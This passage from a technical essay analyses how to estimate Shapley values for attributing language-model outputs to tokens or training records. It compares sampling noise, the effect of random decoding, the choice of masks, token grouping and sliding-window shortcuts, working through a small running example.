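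Neither benchmark tests stratification, pairing or control variates on a text of 100 tokens or more, and Yang and colleagues compared only the two basic estimators. Any figure for the gain on long text is therefore an extrapolation. Reversed orders are proven exact for two-way interactions at every length, but the factor of 21 on Crime depends on how that model behaves.

Someone with a long text could test the methods on it without knowing the true Shapley values. An unbiased estimator's MSE equals its variance, and 20 or 30 repeated runs are enough to estimate that. Estimating a biased method's MSE also requires a reference for the true values, such as the average of many permutation walks, and the comparison has to allow for the noise in that reference.

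### Sampling noise with 15 records

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) provide such a measurement for a current language model in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, though their players are whole records instead of tokens. They wanted to find faulty records in language-model training data. For each of 200 target records, they used the 15 most similar records as examples that could appear in the prompt. The value of a coalition is the log-probability that the model assigns to the target's response when the coalition's examples are in the prompt.

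They estimated the Shapley values from 20 random orders, which took 301 calls per target. Storing the value of the full set would have saved 19 of these calls, unless the examples appear in the prompt in the sampled order, because the full set then has a different value each time. They then split the orders into two halves and ranked the records using each half. The average rank correlation between the halves was 0.73.

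By the formula above, the error variance with 10 orders was 0.37 times the variance between the records. With all 20 orders it would halve, and two full runs would have a correlation of about 0.84. A correlation of 0.95 would take about 70 orders, or nearly 1,000 calls for only 15 players.

Song and colleagues used this result to judge a score that takes far less computation, the change in log-probability when a record is the only example in the prompt. It takes 16 calls, and its average correlation with the estimates from all 20 orders was 0.66. A score that matched the true Shapley values exactly would have a correlation of about 0.92 with those estimates, so 0.92 is a better benchmark than the 0.73 between the halves, which they describe as close to the score's result. The score still captures much of the ranking, since its correlation was positive for all 200 targets.

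In the running game, this score measures only what a record adds when it comes first, which is 2, 1 or 0. These values rank the records correctly but are far too low. Another 16 calls would give the value of the full set and of each set with one record missing. Averaging what each record adds when it comes first and when it comes last would then cancel the error from all two-way interactions.

The same design takes 258 calls for a text of 128 tokens. In the padded game, it gives tokens 1, 2 and 3 values of about 7, 6 and 3 instead of 6, 5 and 2, with no variation between runs. The error of 1 for token 1 is slightly less than the standard error of 15 random orders, which take over seven times as many calls. But repeating the design doesn't reduce the error, and the error grows with the interaction order. If ten tokens add an amount c only when all ten are present, the design gives each about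 c/2 instead of c/10.

### Random decoding

A log-probability is the same each time the program computes it, apart from small numerical differences, but a generated answer usually varies because language models pick each next token at random from a probability distribution. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines how this randomness affects Shapley values. In its experiments, the value of a coalition is the similarity between the answers to the shortened prompt and the full one, so two calls with the same coalition can return different values.

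If the program generates a new answer each time a coalition comes up, the intermediate values no longer cancel, so the Shapley values need not add up to v(full) − v(empty). Naudot and colleagues restore this sum by storing one answer for each coalition and reusing it.

Storing the answers makes the calculation consistent but doesn't remove the randomness. Suppose each value in the running game has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the program evaluates all eight coalitions once and stores the results, token 1's Shapley value still has a standard error of 0.75 from one run to the next. In each run, the three Shapley values still add up exactly to the measured total. Naudot and colleagues also find that a player with no effect gets zero, but only if its measured contributions are all zero. With random answers, an irrelevant word will usually show some effect.

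For a long text, decoding noise affects permutation walks much more than KernelSHAP. Let τ be the standard deviation of the noise in one call. Each marginal contribution is the difference of two noisy values, so its noise variance is 2τ². With 15 orders of 128 tokens, the noise alone gives every token a standard error of 0.37τ. Reversing the orders doesn't help, because the noise in one walk is independent of the noise in the other. KernelSHAP uses all 2,000 calls for every token, which reduces this error to about 0.07τ, with or without pairing. If answers are random, this is a good reason to prefer a regression to permutation walks, even for a text without interactions, where a single walk would be exact if there were no noise.

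Naudot and colleagues allow for averaging several answers per coalition. On a long text, it is better to use those calls for new coalitions. Let V be the variance per coalition from the choice of coalitions and W the variance from decoding. With r answers for each coalition and B calls in total, the variance of the estimate is

(V + W/r) / (B/r) = (rV + W) / B

which is smallest for r = 1. The empty and the full text are exceptions, because the program uses their stored values throughout and new coalitions never average out the noise in them.

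Comparing each coalition's answer with the full prompt's answer introduces another error of this kind. If the full prompt's answer is random, a different one would change the value of every coalition, and more sampling wouldn't reveal the error. Scoring the log-probability of one fixed answer, as Song and colleagues do, avoids decoding noise. Always choosing the most likely next token also makes the output repeatable, but small changes in the prompt can then switch the answer abruptly, which tends to create high-order interactions.

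### The choice of mask

More sampling can't remove the effect of the mask, which is the rule for handling absent tokens. With 128 tokens, a typical call applies that rule to about 64 of them. Naudot and colleagues delete the absent tokens, so a coalition is a shorter prompt. The empty coalition is an empty string, which is still a valid input for which the model produces an answer.

A user can test with fairly little computation whether the choice of mask matters by evaluating the same orders with both masks. Suppose a token's contributions have variance σ² under each mask and a correlation of 0.9 between them. With shared orders, the difference has a variance of 0.2σ² per order, compared with 2σ² for separate orders, so the test needs a tenth as many orders for the same precision. If the difference for a token is larger than its sampling error, the choice of mask affects that token's estimate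 more than further sampling would. Filling gaps with randomly chosen words avoids dependence on a single filler but makes the value function noisy again, as random decoding does.

### Grouping tokens

The simplest way to reduce the number of calls is to group tokens into fewer players. If 128 tokens form 16 phrases of eight, an order takes 15 calls instead of 127, and 2,000 calls cover 133 orders or 66 reversed pairs. With ten groups, such as the sentences of a paragraph, the program can evaluate all 1,024 coalitions. In Fumagalli and colleagues' image game, the 16 players are likewise large squares of the picture.

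Grouping tokens changes the quantity being estimated. Suppose tokens 1 and 2 of the running game form one phrase. The phrase alone is worth 7, token 3 alone is worth 0, and together they are worth 13, so the Shapley values are 10 for the phrase and 3 for token 3. As separate tokens, 1 and 2 had values of 6 and 5, or 11 together, and token 3 had 2. Grouping splits the three-way interaction, worth 6, between two players instead of three, so token 3 gets 3 of it instead of 2.

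A two-way interaction causes no such change, because the totals are the same as when every token is a separate player. If both of its tokens are in the same phrase, the phrase gets all of it, and if they are in different phrases, each phrase gets half. Grouping therefore changes the totals only if an interaction involves at least three tokens and the phrases contain unequal numbers of them. Boundaries that keep closely connected words together reduce the problem, but they can also hide a large effect, because a phrase with one strongly positive and one strongly negative word may have a value near zero.

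Naudot and colleagues offer another shortcut that keeps the individual tokens. They move a window of a few neighbouring tokens along the text, leaving everything outside it present. They calculate exact Shapley values within each window, then average each token's values over all the windows that contain it. With a five-token window and stored values, a 128-token text takes exactly 2,000 calls, and there is no sampling error.

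However, this result can be far from the Shapley value. If the three important tokens of the padded game are at least five places apart, no window contains two of them. Each token then gets credit for all the value that the full text loses without it. The three credits are 12, 11 and 6, which add up to 29, although the full text has a value of only 13. The method suits texts in which words interact mainly with their neighbours, but not prompts in which a question at the end refers to a fact at the beginning.

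One can also start with phrases and then divide the most important one into its tokens. Dividing one of 16 eight-token phrases leaves 15 phrases and eight single tokens, so there are 23 players and each order takes 22 calls. The values of the eight tokens may not add up to the earlier value of their phrase. In the running game, dividing the phrase of tokens 1 and 2 raises its total from 10 to 11.
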